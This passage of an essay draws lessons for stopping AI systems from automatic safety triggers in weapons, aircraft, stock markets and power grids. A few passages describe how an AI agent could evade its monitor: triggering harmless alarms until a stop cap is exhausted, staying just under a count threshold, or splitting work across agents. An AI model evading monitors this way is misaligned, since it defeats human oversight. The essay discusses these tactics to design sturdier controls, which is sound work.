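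Two weeks earlier, Army officials had received Israeli data showing that the search area shifted by 20% after 8 hours. They wrote a correction but did not use the data to work out how long a battery could safely run. On 21 February, they told users that "very long run times" could cause trouble, but did not say how long that was. The corrected software reached Dhahran the day after the attack.

Restarting the computer would have reset the clock in 60 to 90 seconds. One restart every 8 hours would have kept the shift to about 55 metres and put the battery out of action for about 0.3% of the time. The crew had no reason to restart it, since the screen shows no target both when the system is searching the wrong place and when there is nothing to find.

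### An automatic system that saves pilots

Automatic intervention can also work well. In 2014 the US Air Force began fitting F-16 fighters with the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS). Pilots sometimes fly into the ground because they lose consciousness in a hard turn, become disoriented, or fixate on a target. An unconscious pilot can't respond to a warning, so the system has to act by itself.

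Auto GCAS continually predicts the path the jet would follow if it pulled up now, and compares that path with a stored map of the terrain. When the jet has almost no margin left, the system rolls the wings level, pulls the nose up, and returns control to the pilot. In 2016 a student pilot passed out during a training flight in Arizona, and the jet went into a steep dive. Auto GCAS pulled the jet out of the dive as the instructor shouted over the radio for the student to recover. By the early 2020s, the Air Force had credited the system with saving at least 10 aircraft and 11 pilots.

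The system waits until the last moment when recovery is still possible, by which time an alert pilot would normally have acted. An earlier trigger would interfere with deliberate low flying, and pilots might then turn the system off. The manoeuvre is brief, and its direction is almost always right because the danger is below. MCAS, by contrast, pushed a plane towards the ground based on one sensor, soon after take-off, when the plane had little height to spare.

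Pilots can override Auto GCAS at any time, and they may need to, because a needless pull-up could put a jet in another aircraft's path. Reactor operators, by contrast, cannot cancel a shutdown that is still required. Auto GCAS depends on good map and position data. A count of lives saved doesn't show how often it has intervened needlessly.

### Designing for faulty inputs

Cross-checking inputs is useful only if the designer also decides what happens when the inputs disagree. MCAS can switch itself off because pilots can still fly the plane without it. A Patriot battery has no similarly safe option when a missile may be approaching, because firing could kill a friendly pilot and holding fire could kill the people it protects. An AI agent that is sorting documents can wait while someone finds out why two monitors disagree, but one that patients depend on needs a fallback in place before it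 stops.

Limits on how often a trigger can act need more care with AI than with MCAS. If a faulty monitor keeps stopping an agent after staff have cleared it, a cap on the number of stops would let the agent resume work. But an agent that manipulates its monitor could set off harmless alarms until it reached the cap, and then the monitor could no longer stop it. It would be safer to keep the agent paused after a repeated alarm and have someone test the monitor. Limits on what a trigger can shut down are easier to justify. For example, a trigger that relies on a single uncertain signal might be allowed to suspend one agent's credentials but need a second kind of evidence before it shuts down a whole service.

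Operators also need to know what the machine is doing and what it will do next. In Hawley's account, the decisive error in the F/A-18 case was that an officer did not realise or remember that "ready" meant "fire". An alarm about an AI agent should show which signal caused it, what has already stopped, and what will happen if nobody responds. Staff should practise with the confusing alarms that a real fault would produce, which Boeing's simulator tests left out. They should also record every rescue, including those that ended well.

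The two crashes and the 2003 shootdowns happened because a system actively intervened, so they count more against automatic counterattacks, such as "hunter/killer" agents, than against automatic pauses. The Dhahran failure is closer to the problem of stopping AI, because the danger was real and the system meant to respond had lost track of it without giving any warning. A developer could check for this kind of failure by regularly giving the monitor a harmless imitation of a dangerous action and pausing the agent if no alarm follows.

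## Allowing for people who see the halt coming: stock market circuit breakers

A stock market circuit breaker automatically halts trading after a large fall in prices. Investors know the threshold and can watch the market approach it. Share prices depend on what investors expect, including whether they expect trading to stop, whereas the pressure in a reactor doesn't rise because the control rods are about to drop. A circuit breaker can therefore change the prices it measures, even when its data are perfect.

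### How a market-wide halt works

The US trigger compares the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large American companies' share prices, with its closing value on the previous trading day. A New York Stock Exchange filing in the Federal Register (2021) gives three thresholds:

| Fall since the previous close | Before 3:25 p.m. | From 3:25 p.m. |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | 15-minute halt | No halt |
| 13% | 15-minute halt | No halt |
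| 20% | Market closes for the day | Market closes for the day |

Each 15-minute halt can happen only once a day. After a halt, shares reopen through auctions, which collect orders and match them at a single price. The halt also covers options and futures, contracts whose value depends on share prices, because sellers could otherwise move to those markets.

US exchanges adopted circuit breakers after 19 October 1987, when the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, fell 22.6% in a day. A presidential task force concluded that planned halts were better than "the unavoidable circuit breakers of chaos and system failure". A pause gives investors time to check the news and look for bargains. It may also interrupt a run, in which people sell because they expect others to sell. *Circuit breakers and market runs* (Bongaerts, De Luca and Van Achter, 2024) compares such runs with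 the one on Silicon Valley Bank.

The first rule, from 1988, halted trading when the Dow fell 250 points, which was then about 12%. As share prices rose, 250 points became a smaller percentage of the index. The exchanges raised the threshold to 350 points in January 1997, but when the Dow fell that far on 27 October, it was down only 4.54%. Trading stopped for 30 minutes. Within 24 minutes of reopening, the Dow was down 550 points, the second threshold, and the market closed for the day. Staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator, concluded that the thresholds were far too low. Many also suspected that setting the two thresholds so close together had encouraged selling after the first halt.

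In 1998, after a halt that looked unnecessary, the exchanges loosened the trigger by switching to percentages and setting the first threshold at 10%. In the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, the Dow fell about 9% and rebounded within minutes without triggering a halt, so the exchanges lowered the threshold to 7%. The SEC made the current version permanent in *Self-Regulatory Organizations; New York Stock Exchange LLC; Notice of Filing* (2022), which also requires testing and a report after any halt.

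### Pausing one share at a time

Some shares traded for as little as one cent during the flash crash, even though the market as a whole never fell far enough to trigger its circuit breaker. Regulators responded with "limit up-limit down", which bans trades outside a band around each share's average price over the previous five minutes. WatersTechnology's *SEC Modifies 'Flash Crash' Circuit Breaker Rules* gives the original widths as 5% for shares in major indexes and 10% for most others, doubled near the opening and close. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses for five minutes.

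These pauses can spread. On 24 August 2015, the S&P 500 fell about 5% soon after opening, and trading paused 1,278 times across 471 shares and exchange-traded funds. Traders normally keep a fund's price close to the value of the shares it holds by buying whichever is cheaper and selling the other. With some of those shares paused or not yet open, traders couldn't tell what the funds were worth, and many withdrew. Some funds then fell far below the value of their holdings, paused, reopened and paused again.

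Exchanges afterwards changed how a paused share reopens. If an auction can't match orders within a set price range, it now continues while the range gradually widens, and other exchanges wait for it to finish. The March 2020 halts were a partial test of this method, since not every exchange yet used it after a market-wide halt. According to the Federal Register filing, funds that reopened this way were less likely to pause again within 30 minutes.

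Pauses were still common that month. Law360's *March Trading Halts May Complicate Securities Class Actions* reports that pauses affected more than 28% of listed stocks, compared with 1.4% in January. Moise (2023) finds that pauses interfere with trading and fragment the market when it is under stress.

### The magnet effect

An investor who expects a halt has a reason to sell before it starts. A fund may need cash to repay investors, or may want to respond to news that arrives while the market is closed. If it sells early, the price falls and a halt becomes more likely, which gives other investors a reason to sell too. Economists call this the magnet effect, because the threshold seems to pull the price towards it.

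Suppose eight funds hold shares that they may need to sell. The most nervous fund sells once it puts the chance of a halt at 10%, the next at 15%, and so on up to 45%. Each sale lowers the price enough to add 5 percentage points to the chance of a halt. At 9%, nobody sells. If bad news raises the chance to 10%, the first fund sells and raises it to 15%, so the second sells too. By the time all eight have sold, the chance is 50%. If bargain hunters bought enough shares that each sale added only 4 points, the first sale would raise the chance to just 14%, and the second fund would not sell.

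Subrahmanyam (1994) made an early version of this argument in *Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility*. The model has two trading periods and includes investors who have to trade for reasons other than private information about the shares. Without a circuit breaker, they spread their trades over both periods, which moves the price less. If a halt might prevent them from trading in the second period, they trade more in the first, which moves the price further and makes a halt more likely.

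Subrahmanyam also considers a halt that covers both a main market and a smaller one. Some investors move to the smaller market in advance, which makes prices there more variable. Extending a halt to every market therefore stops people from trading elsewhere once it begins, but they can still rearrange their trades beforehand.

Chen, Petukhov and Wang (2017), in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, get a magnet effect even with investors who understand the market perfectly well. Their model has one stock, a safe bond and two groups of investors who disagree about how fast the company's payout will grow. The optimists borrow to buy more stock. Trading stops for the rest of the day if the price falls to

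(1 − α) × S₀

where S₀ is the opening price and α is the permitted fall, such as 0.07.

Without a circuit breaker, the price is an average of what the two groups think the stock is worth, weighted by their wealth. During a halt, the optimists cannot sell if bad news arrives, and anyone who has borrowed to buy stock might be unable to repay. The optimists therefore have to sell the stock they bought with borrowed money before the halt, and the price has to fall far enough for the pessimists to buy it. Expecting this, the optimists start selling earlier, which lowers the price and makes it more volatile as it nears the threshold.

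The effect is stronger when the pessimists hold a small share of the wealth. Suppose that optimists value a share at $100 and pessimists value it at $90. If the optimists own 90% of the wealth, the price is about $99 and has to fall by about 9% to reach the pessimists' value. If each group owns half, the price starts at $95 and has to fall by about 5%.

The model also gives a possible reason why regulators might choose a threshold that is too tight. They may use past price movements to estimate how often it would be crossed, but nobody was selling to avoid a halt when those prices were recorded. Once the rule exists, such selling makes crossings more common than they estimated.

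However, the researchers deliberately assume a market without panic or missing information, so their model includes the harms of a halt but not the problems a halt could fix. It therefore can't show that circuit breakers do more harm than good. A halt in the model also lasts until the end of the day, which should make investors more anxious to sell than a 15-minute halt would.

The published version by Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024) adds a test on real prices. According to Vereckey's *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*, the researchers studied trades in S&P 500 futures from 2013 to 2020 and found that as the market neared a threshold, volatility and trading volume rose and sharp falls became more likely. This matches the model, but markets usually approach a 7% fall on days of very bad news, when prices would be volatile with or without a circuit breaker. A stronger test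 would compare these falls with similar ones in a market that has no threshold.

### Four days in China

China provided something close to that comparison. After its CSI 300 share index fell 45% in three months in 2015, regulators introduced a circuit breaker on 1 January 2016 to steady the market. A 5% move in the index would halt trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% move would close the market for the day.

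On 4 January, the first trading day of the year, the index reached 5% down at 1:12 p.m. After the halt, it reached 7% down in only about six minutes of trading. UBS Securities, in a report carried by cnyes (2016), found that those six minutes accounted for 11% of the day's trading in the index's shares. They were only about 4% of the time the market was open, so shares traded at more than twice the day's average rate.

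Before trading opened on 5 January, the regulator defended the rule in a statement printed by Science and Technology Daily's *证监会发声明回应大股东减持、熔断机制* (2016). It credited the halt with some cooling effect and said that the market would need time to adjust. On 7 January, the index was down 5% after about 12 minutes, and 7% within two minutes of reopening. Tang (2016) reports that the index overshot both thresholds, falling 5.38% by the first halt and 7.21% by the second, because trades continued while computers calculated the index and carried out the halt order.

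China suspended the rule that evening, after four trading days. According to Kankanews (2016), the regulator blamed the magnet effect, saying that investors trading early had made the index reach the thresholds faster. But Fortune's *China suspends market circuit breaker after stock rout* (2016) reported that the regulator also denied that the circuit breaker was the main reason for the slump. Investors had other reasons to sell, including weak economic figures and the approaching end of a ban on sales by large shareholders.

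Jian, Zhu and colleagues, in *Intraday price jumps, market liquidity, and the magnet effect of circuit breakers*, studied CSI 300 futures minute by minute. As the index approached the 5% threshold, sudden price jumps became significantly more likely, but further falls did not, and ordinary volatility stayed about the same. They found no such pattern in an earlier period when the index fell just as far without a circuit breaker in place. Near the threshold, more investors wanted to trade immediately, while the supply of standing offers to buy and sell hardly changed.

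This is better evidence of a magnet effect than a simple rise in volatility, but it is weak. The researchers found 10 jumps in 624 minutes with the circuit breaker, compared with 13 in the 2,700 minutes just before it took effect. Their main test also leaves out trading after the first halt, when the rush to sell seemed most obvious. Other research on those four days found no magnet effect between the two thresholds. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China*, by Wang, Kim and colleagues, concludes that the halts failed to stabilise the market.

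Whatever the magnet effect contributed, China had repeated the American mistake of 1997. Its second threshold was only 2 percentage points beyond the first, and crossing it closed the market for the day, so investors who had just sat through one halt had good reason to sell before the next.

### Four halts in March 2020

The current US thresholds had their first real test when the COVID-19 pandemic began. The Federal Register filing describes four halts in ten days, all at the 7% threshold:

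| Date | Halt began | Lowest point of the day | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34 a.m. | −8.0% | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35 a.m. | −9.6% | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30 a.m. | −12.2% | −12.0% |
| 18 March | 12:56 p.m. | −9.8% | −5.2% |

The circuit breakers worked, with a few delays. Exchanges halted more than 9,000 securities, and every stock in the S&P 500 reopened within 15 minutes of the end of each halt. The main futures exchange learned of each halt on a conference call and then had to stop trading by hand, which took about a minute. Traders exchanged roughly 4,400 contracts in the meantime.

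A working group concluded that the halts had calmed the market and that there was no evidence of a magnet effect at 7% or 13%. It argued partly that the index kept falling after the halts and then settled at levels unrelated to either threshold. That is reasonable evidence against a magnet effect at the 13% threshold, which the index approached on 16 March without reaching. It is little evidence against one at 7%, because investors could have rushed to sell before the halt and then kept selling in response to bad news.

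The group had better evidence from 11 March, when the index fell as much as 6.07% but didn't reach 7%. On 18 March, the only day when a halt followed a gradual slide, the number of shares on offer at the best prices just before the halt was close to January's level for most groups of securities. The other three halts came within six minutes of the opening, after bad news overnight, so there was little chance to observe a gradual rush towards the threshold.

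The exchanges and their industry advisers were judging their own rule in the MWCB Working Group's *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021). The World Federation of Exchanges, which published *New Research Finds Circuit Breakers Effective as Tools to Manage Volatility*, is also an industry group. Its researchers used detailed trading records and found that traders held back from aggressive trading just before the halts, the opposite of a magnet effect.

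The halts had mixed effects on the market afterwards. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* compared changes across groups of stocks and found that the halts made prices more volatile immediately after reopening, but also brought in buyers for the stocks that had fallen most. Chen told Vereckey that the market had shown no obvious signs of dysfunction before the halts and would probably have been fine without them.

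The Chinese and American results are easier to reconcile if the magnet effect depends on what investors lose by being unable to trade during a halt. After a 7% fall, American investors have to wait 15 minutes to trade again, and the next threshold is 6 percentage points away. Chinese investors had to wait until the next day. Nobody knows how Americans would behave near a 20% fall, which also closes the market for the day, because the S&P 500 has never come close to triggering that halt. On 4 April 2025, after the United States announced new tariffs, the index closed about 6% down without triggering any halt. Three days later, circuit breakers briefly stopped trading in Japanese share futures.

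Chen recommends setting thresholds wide enough that ordinary news doesn't trigger a halt. He also recommends looking for direct signs that a market has stopped working, such as disorderly trading, instead of relying on price alone. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* finds in a theoretical model that a trigger based on volatility weakens the magnet effect. But investors can also anticipate a volatility trigger, and a more complicated signal is harder for them to check.

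### When officials decide

If officials decide case by case, investors have no fixed threshold to trade ahead of. That should weaken the magnet effect, but investors then have to guess what the officials will do and whose interests they will protect.

Hong Kong's stock exchange closed for the rest of the week after the crash of 19 October 1987, citing panic and a backlog of unsettled trades. Investors had no published rule that would have led them to expect a four-day closure. When the exchange reopened on 26 October, the main index fell by about a third in one day. Part of that fall would have happened anyway because other markets had also dropped, but the closure had kept investors from selling or raising cash while the news got worse.

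The London Metal Exchange (LME) went further in March 2022. Nickel prices had soared as companies that had bet on a fall tried to close their positions by buying. On 8 March, the price more than doubled in a few hours and briefly passed $100,000 a tonne. The exchange suspended nickel trading that morning and cancelled all the day's nickel trades, worth about $12 billion. It feared that its members would have to provide nearly $20 billion in extra security at the new price, and that several would go bankrupt. The market stayed closed for more than a week.

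Elliott Associates, a hedge fund, and Jane Street, a trading firm, sued for about $470 million over the cancelled trades. The High Court in London ruled for the exchange in 2023, and the Court of Appeal rejected Elliott's appeal in 2024. The courts found that the exchange had acted within its powers, but not that it had made the best choice. Suspending trading prevented new deals, but cancelling trades took profits from some firms to rescue others.

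The LME also had an automatic safeguard, price bands that blocked orders too far from the current price. Staff on the night shift had used their discretion to suspend the bands as the price climbed. This weakened an early, limited trigger and left senior managers with a much harder decision in the morning. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority later fined the exchange £9.2 million for poor controls.

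Smaller discretionary halts raise similar doubts about motives. In *Why can't I trade?*, Zechman describes a study of halts that US exchanges called in individual stocks between 2012 and 2015. The researchers found that the halts reflected the preferences of the exchanges' constituents as well as the stated aim of limiting volatility. A published rule makes such favouritism easier to detect, because outsiders can check whether the same conditions led to the same decision.

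### Publishing the threshold or keeping it secret

Traders who sell early to avoid being caught in a halt aren't quite gaming the trigger, because they don't want it to fire. Others do adjust their trading to control whether it fires. In *The ex ante effects of trade halting rules on informed trading strategies* (Subrahmanyam, 1997), traders with private information trade less to avoid causing a halt, and small investors end up paying more to trade. Someone who would profit from a halt could do the reverse and sell just enough to push the price past the threshold.

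Choosing the threshold at random and keeping it secret would spread the anticipation over a wider range of losses without removing it. Suppose that an exchange secretly picked a new threshold between 5% and 9% each morning, with every value equally likely. When the threshold is publicly known to be 7%, a market that is down 6.9% needs to fall only another 0.1 percentage points for a halt to be certain. With the secret threshold, the same small fall would cause a halt only about 5% of the time, so investors would have less reason to rush at that moment. But they would have to start worrying at 5%, and if the market got close to 9% without a halt, they would know that a small further fall would trigger one.

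Secrecy has other disadvantages. As in the hospital example, a rule can change how people prepare only if it is public. Outsiders can't tell whether officials followed a secret rule or quietly changed it, and anyone who learns the number has an unfair advantage. But Winkelmann and Yao (2026), in *Breaking news*, use S&P 500 futures prices to argue that the appeal of a simple public rule has to be weighed against the distortions and bad incentives created when a halt delays the market's response to news.

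With AI, people may respond to a public threshold by rushing to act before a halt or by staying just below the trigger. If companies expect a halt on large training runs, they may hurry to start theirs first, much as investors sell before trading stops, which would bring the danger forward. If a monitor pauses an agent after 100 suspicious actions, a user or the agent itself could stop at 99, or divide the work among several agents. This would lower the monitor's count without reducing the danger. In markets, anticipation mostly risks causing extra halts, but this kind of evasion could cause missed emergencies. Developers who measure their own models have a similar reason not to declare that one has crossed a capability threshold.

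An AI regulator could publish the kinds of danger that require a halt, who can order one and how a system may restart, while keeping the exact test questions and the monitor's settings confidential. Tax authorities similarly publish the law but keep secret the formulas they use to select returns for audit. An outside auditor would need to see the regulator's confidential details and record them before each test, so that nobody could change the threshold after seeing the result.

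## Checking what a stop does to everything connected: power grid blackouts

A single trigger halts trading in US shares, options and futures together, but a power grid has many thousands of separate triggers, each protecting a line, a transformer or a generator. When one fires, the electricity has to take another route or come from somewhere else, which can push another piece of equipment past its own threshold.

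### What a relay measures

A protective relay monitors a piece of electrical equipment and opens its circuit breaker when the readings suggest danger. If a power line touches a tree, for example, a large current flows into the ground and can start a fire. The relay and breaker cut off the current in roughly a tenth of a second, faster than a person could react. Other relays disconnect generators and transformers when the voltage could damage their insulation.

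Many line relays divide voltage by current. The result, called apparent impedance, falls sharply during a short circuit because the voltage drops while the current surges. Suppose a line normally carries 1,000 amperes at 200,000 volts, which gives 200 ohms. A short circuit nearby might reduce this to less than 10 ohms. But relays also act as backups for neighbouring lines, usually after a delay of a second or more. A distant short circuit lowers the impedance less, so the backup needs a higher threshold, say 100 ohms.

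An overload can cross that threshold without any short circuit. If other lines have failed and this one now carries 2,000 amperes at 180,000 volts, the impedance is 90 ohms, and the relay disconnects the line. The delay doesn't prevent this, because the overload outlasts it. Yet the line might have carried the extra current long enough for operators to reduce it.

Suppose four parallel lines can each carry 100 units of power and are each carrying 70. If one disconnects, the other three carry about 93 each. If a second disconnects, the last two have to carry 140 each, so they soon disconnect as well. Engineers call this a cascade. Operators could stop it after the second failure by load shedding, which means deliberately disconnecting some customers to keep the rest supplied. Cutting 80 of the 280 units of demand would bring the last two lines back to 100 each.

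### The hour before the 2003 blackout

On 14 August 2003, about 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost power. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Interim Report* (2003) puts the lost demand at 61,800 megawatts (MW). Some parts of the United States had no power for two days, and parts of Ontario had rolling blackouts for more than a week.

The task force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) is the main account of the causes. The cascade began in northern Ohio, where the utility FirstEnergy had let trees grow too tall near its lines. Between 3:05 and 3:42 p.m., three major lines in the Cleveland area touched trees and disconnected. The first was carrying 44% of its rated load, the second 88% and the third 93%, as each loss pushed more power onto the remaining lines. The relays worked correctly in disconnecting these lines, since each had a real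 short circuit.

Smaller lines then began to fail. At 4:06 p.m. a backup relay disconnected another major line, Sammis–Star. The line had touched nothing, but its high current and low voltage had brought the apparent impedance below the relay's threshold. Relays soon disconnected other overloaded lines for the same reason, and power surged through Michigan and Ontario to northern Ohio. By 4:13 p.m. the cascade was essentially over. More than 500 generating units had shut down, and failures that had affected only one corner of Ohio in the first hour had spread to eight states and a Canadian province in seven minutes.

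Operators could have used that hour to shed load. Investigators calculated that shedding about 1,500 MW around Cleveland and Akron before Sammis–Star failed might have prevented the wider blackout. Nobody shed this load, which was only 2.4% of the demand eventually lost. FirstEnergy's alarm software had failed without warning at 2:14 p.m., so the control room received no alarms as the lines disconnected. Other utilities and power plants phoned to report problems, but the staff were slow to see how serious the situation was. Oil & Gas Journal's *Task force* (2004) lists operator error among the final report's causes, along with poor line maintenance and too little support for the region's voltage.

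A stricter instruction to shed load would probably have changed little, because the operators didn't know they had an emergency. Cleveland needed an automatic trigger that responded to low voltage. The usual trigger responds to falling grid frequency and wouldn't have helped, because Ohio's frequency stayed near normal as long as the state was connected to the rest of the eastern grid.

US rules now limit how sensitive line relays can be. In general, a relay must not disconnect a line that is carrying 150% of its four-hour rating, even if the voltage has dropped to 85% of normal. If the line in the earlier example is rated at 1,600 amperes, its relay has to tolerate 2,400 amperes at 170,000 volts. In a simplified calculation, that is about 71 ohms, so the relay's threshold has to be lower than that. The relay would then leave the line connected during the overload at 90 ohms. With the lower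 threshold, the relay may no longer detect some distant short circuits, so engineers need another backup for those.

### Twenty-one seconds in Spain

On 28 April 2025, all of mainland Spain and Portugal lost power. This time the voltage was too high. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a briefing from the association of European grid operators, describes the blackout as the first of that kind in Europe. A panel of 49 experts investigated it. The panel's leaders came from two grid operators that the blackout had not affected, according to ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout*.

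Grid voltage depends largely on reactive power, energy that flows back and forth in every cycle without doing useful work. Lightly loaded high-voltage lines produce reactive power, which raises the voltage, and generators can absorb it to lower the voltage. If a generator that is absorbing reactive power disconnects because the voltage is too high, the voltage rises further for every other generator.

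In the half hour before the blackout, power twice began to swing back and forth between regions of the grid. Operators in Spain and France calmed the swings by reducing exports and reconnecting lines. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* explains that these measures also raised the voltage. Then, after 12:32 p.m., large wind and solar plants cut their output by about 500 MW. They were set to absorb reactive power in fixed proportion to their output, whatever the voltage, so they absorbed less of it as their output fell, and the voltage climbed.

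| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects, cutting off 355 MW of generation |
| 12:33:16 | 727 MW disconnects near Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 to 12:33:18 | 928 MW disconnects across five provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect |
| 12:33:24 | The last link to France disconnects |
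| 12:33:29 | The blackout is complete |

The three large disconnections removed 2,010 MW in 21 seconds. The demand lost was nearly 16 times as much, at 25,638 MW in Spain and 5,900 MW in Portugal, according to the trade publication Digital Substation. Restoring power took up to 16 hours.

Some of the relays should not have acted when they did. Digital Substation reports that at least ten disconnections broke the applicable rules. Some relays were set to trip below the voltage their plants had to tolerate, and others tripped instantly when a short delay might have let a brief spike pass. Modern Power Systems reports that the 400,000-volt grid was at 417,900 volts when the Granada transformer disconnected, still within the usual European limit of 420,000.

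Correct settings might not have prevented the blackout. Spain allowed its grid to run at up to 435,000 volts, and some generators only had to stay connected up to that voltage. They could therefore disconnect as soon as the grid exceeded its limit without breaking the rules. The panel found no single cause, but in its simulations, more spare capacity to absorb reactive power could have prevented the cascade.

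Spain had some of that capacity but couldn't use it in time. At 12:32, about 58% of the capacity of its shunt reactors, which absorb reactive power, was connected. Operators had disconnected some of the rest minutes earlier, when the swings had pulled the voltage down, and had to reconnect it by hand. Even well-informed operators had almost no time to act once the large disconnections began, unlike in Ohio, where people had an hour but lacked the information.

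Automatic load shedding worked as designed but did not prevent the blackout. When demand exceeds supply, generators slow down and the frequency falls below its normal 50 hertz. European grids respond by disconnecting customers in steps between 49 and 48 hertz, and Carbon Brief describes this happening as the frequency dropped to 48. But cutting demand leaves lines more lightly loaded, which tends to raise the voltage. It can also disconnect rooftop solar panels on the same circuits when supply is already short. Spain's grid operator, Red Eléctrica (2025), concluded that load shedding on its own network was correct. That may well be true, but it shows only that the trigger met a specification written for a different emergency.

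### Settings chosen for the whole grid

A solar plant's owner pays for equipment that high voltage destroys, while other people bear most of the losses from a blackout, so the owner has a reason to choose a sensitive relay. Even an owner who cared about the public might do the same, because one plant disconnecting usually makes little difference to the grid. The danger comes when many plants disconnect together. Since triggers that suit each plant can be wrong for the grid as a whole, someone has to set them with the whole system in mind. An early draft of European connection rules from ENTSO-E advises that the grid and its power plants "need to be considered as one entity".

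One remedy is a ride-through requirement, which makes equipment stay connected through a disturbance of a given size and length. For example, a New York contract clause reproduced in Law Insider's *Voltage Regulators* forbids large power plants from disconnecting because of abnormal frequency unless it lasts longer than a set time, so the owner can still protect the plant from a lasting problem. But regulators have to know what the equipment can withstand, or the rule will either damage it or allow needless disconnections.

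Engineers also stagger the delays. The relay nearest a short circuit acts at once. The next one waits a fraction of a second, so it disconnects a larger part of the grid only if the first has failed.

Identical devices may also need different thresholds. Germany once required small solar installations to disconnect as soon as the frequency reached 50.2 hertz. The rule was harmless when there were few installations, but by 2011 it could have disconnected far more than 3,000 MW at once, the largest sudden loss that European reserves were meant to cover. In 2012 Germany ordered hundreds of thousands of installations to be refitted so that their thresholds were spread over a range.

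Load shedding is an automatic trigger that cuts power to some customers to protect the grid as a whole. Grid operators choose in advance which circuits to cut and usually try to spare hospitals. For a customer who loses power, the cut is a false stop even if it was right for the grid, so the choice can't be left to each customer.

### What has changed since 2025

The expert panel made 21 recommendations, all of them voluntary. They include switching shunt reactors automatically, checking generators' relay settings, and requiring small solar panels to stay connected through brief periods of high voltage. The panel also wants grid operators to investigate unexpected disconnections during ordinary operation. They could then find a wrong setting before it contributes to a blackout, just as the faulty breakers at the Salem reactor should have been found after their first failure.

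Spain has made the most visible progress on voltage control. Since March 2026, wind and solar plants that pass a test have been able to adjust their reactive power in real time, on instructions from Red Eléctrica. By late October, 15,000 MW had qualified, or 46% of eligible capacity, according to *Red Eléctrica habilita ya 15 GW de renovables para dar un empujón* (Acosta, 2026). The Spanish cabinet has also approved a decree updating the technical requirements for connecting to the grid, according to *El Gobierno actualiza los requisitos técnicos de conexión* (Ingenieros.es). In the meantime, Red Eléctrica has scheduled more gas-fired plants to keep the voltage steady, and customers eventually pay the cost.

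The voltage-control rule had taken years to approve. Vélez (2026), in *El Gobierno atribuye el retraso de la CNMC en la norma clave*, reports that Spain's energy secretary blamed the delay on companies that might not have wanted the rule. Red Eléctrica has proposed spending another €607 million on voltage control and damping grid swings, but the regulator criticised it for not making investments it had already planned, according to Monforte (2026), in *La CNMC critica la falta de ejecución de las inversiones planificadas*.

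Spain is also behind schedule in preparing for the next blackout. In October 2026, the European Commission opened proceedings against it over a response plan that had been due in January (RTVE, 2026, *Bruselas abre expediente a España por no actualizar su plan de respuesta*). The same month, Spain's regulator warned that nobody had ever fully tested the process for restoring power (González, 2026, *Spain's competition regulator denounces Red Eléctrica for coordination failures*). The expert panel had recommended realistic tests, at least every three years, of the plants that restart a dead grid.

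### Data centres that disconnect together

Large consumers can also disrupt the grid by protecting themselves. Computers are sensitive to dips in voltage, so data centres switch to batteries and generators when the supply is disturbed. In July 2024 a damaged line in northern Virginia caused six faults in 82 seconds, each with a brief voltage dip. Backup systems at many data centres counted the dips and, after three within a minute, disconnected the sites from the grid until someone reconnected them by hand. About 60 data centres disconnected, and demand fell by some 1,500 MW.

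The counter is a sensible trigger for one building, since repeated dips suggest that worse may follow. But when so many buildings disconnect at once, the grid has more generation than demand, so frequency and voltage rise. Operators kept control in Virginia. A larger loss of demand could make generators disconnect too, as high voltage did in Spain.

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) sets and enforces reliability standards for the grid. Since 2022 it has analysed many similar events, which grid planners' studies had not predicted (NERC, 2026). In some, more than 1,000 MW disappeared within seconds, according to Cuthrell's *NERC Warns AI Data Centers Threaten Grid Reliability* (2026). NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026) warns that such rapid losses leave little or no time for a real-time response, so the settings have to be right beforehand.

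On 4 May 2026, NERC issued an alert at its highest level, *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control*. In it, NERC asks grid companies to collect data centres' protection settings and simulate what happens when many centres disconnect together. It also asks them to test new data centres, if possible by raising and lowering the voltage by 10% with the computers running, and, where owners agree, to improve ride-through as far as the equipment allows.

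Grid companies had to report by August, but the alert sets no penalty for failing to act. It is also addressed to them rather than to the data centres, which control the relevant settings. NERC planned to submit revised standards and registration criteria to the federal energy regulator by 31 December 2026, according to Data Center Frontier's *Why NERC Now Sees AI Data Centers as Grid Actors*. Such standards become mandatory only once the regulator approves them, as Latitude Media points out.

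### If one AI model stopped everywhere

An emergency stop for a widely used AI model could disturb the grid. If the model's servers draw 3,000 MW and stopping it halves their power use, demand would fall by 1,500 MW, as much as in Virginia, though perhaps spread over several regions. The developer could reduce this risk by blocking the model's outputs immediately and lowering the servers' power use over several minutes.

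The effects on customers would probably be more serious. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike distributed a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals postponed procedures. Technicians had to repair many of the computers by hand. An organisation can usually cope with a few broken computers, but this update disabled the main machines and many of the spares at once.

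If an AI model stopped, its users would turn to its competitors, much as power moves to neighbouring lines. Suppose four companies have equal capacity and each uses 80% of it. If one stops, the other three need about 107% of their capacity to serve everyone. They would have to slow down or turn some users away, and without a plan for whom to serve first, a hospital might wait behind people making pictures for fun. No company can make that plan alone, because it doesn't know which of its rivals' customers are hospitals. Falling back on an older model would help only if that model had enough computing power of its own.

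Some affected customers may use the model in safety systems. If a company uses it to monitor other AI agents, stopping it leaves those agents unsupervised. If their access expires without a working monitor, as in the reactor-style design, they stop too. Stopping each agent is safer than letting it run unsupervised, but it extends the shutdown to systems that had nothing wrong with them.

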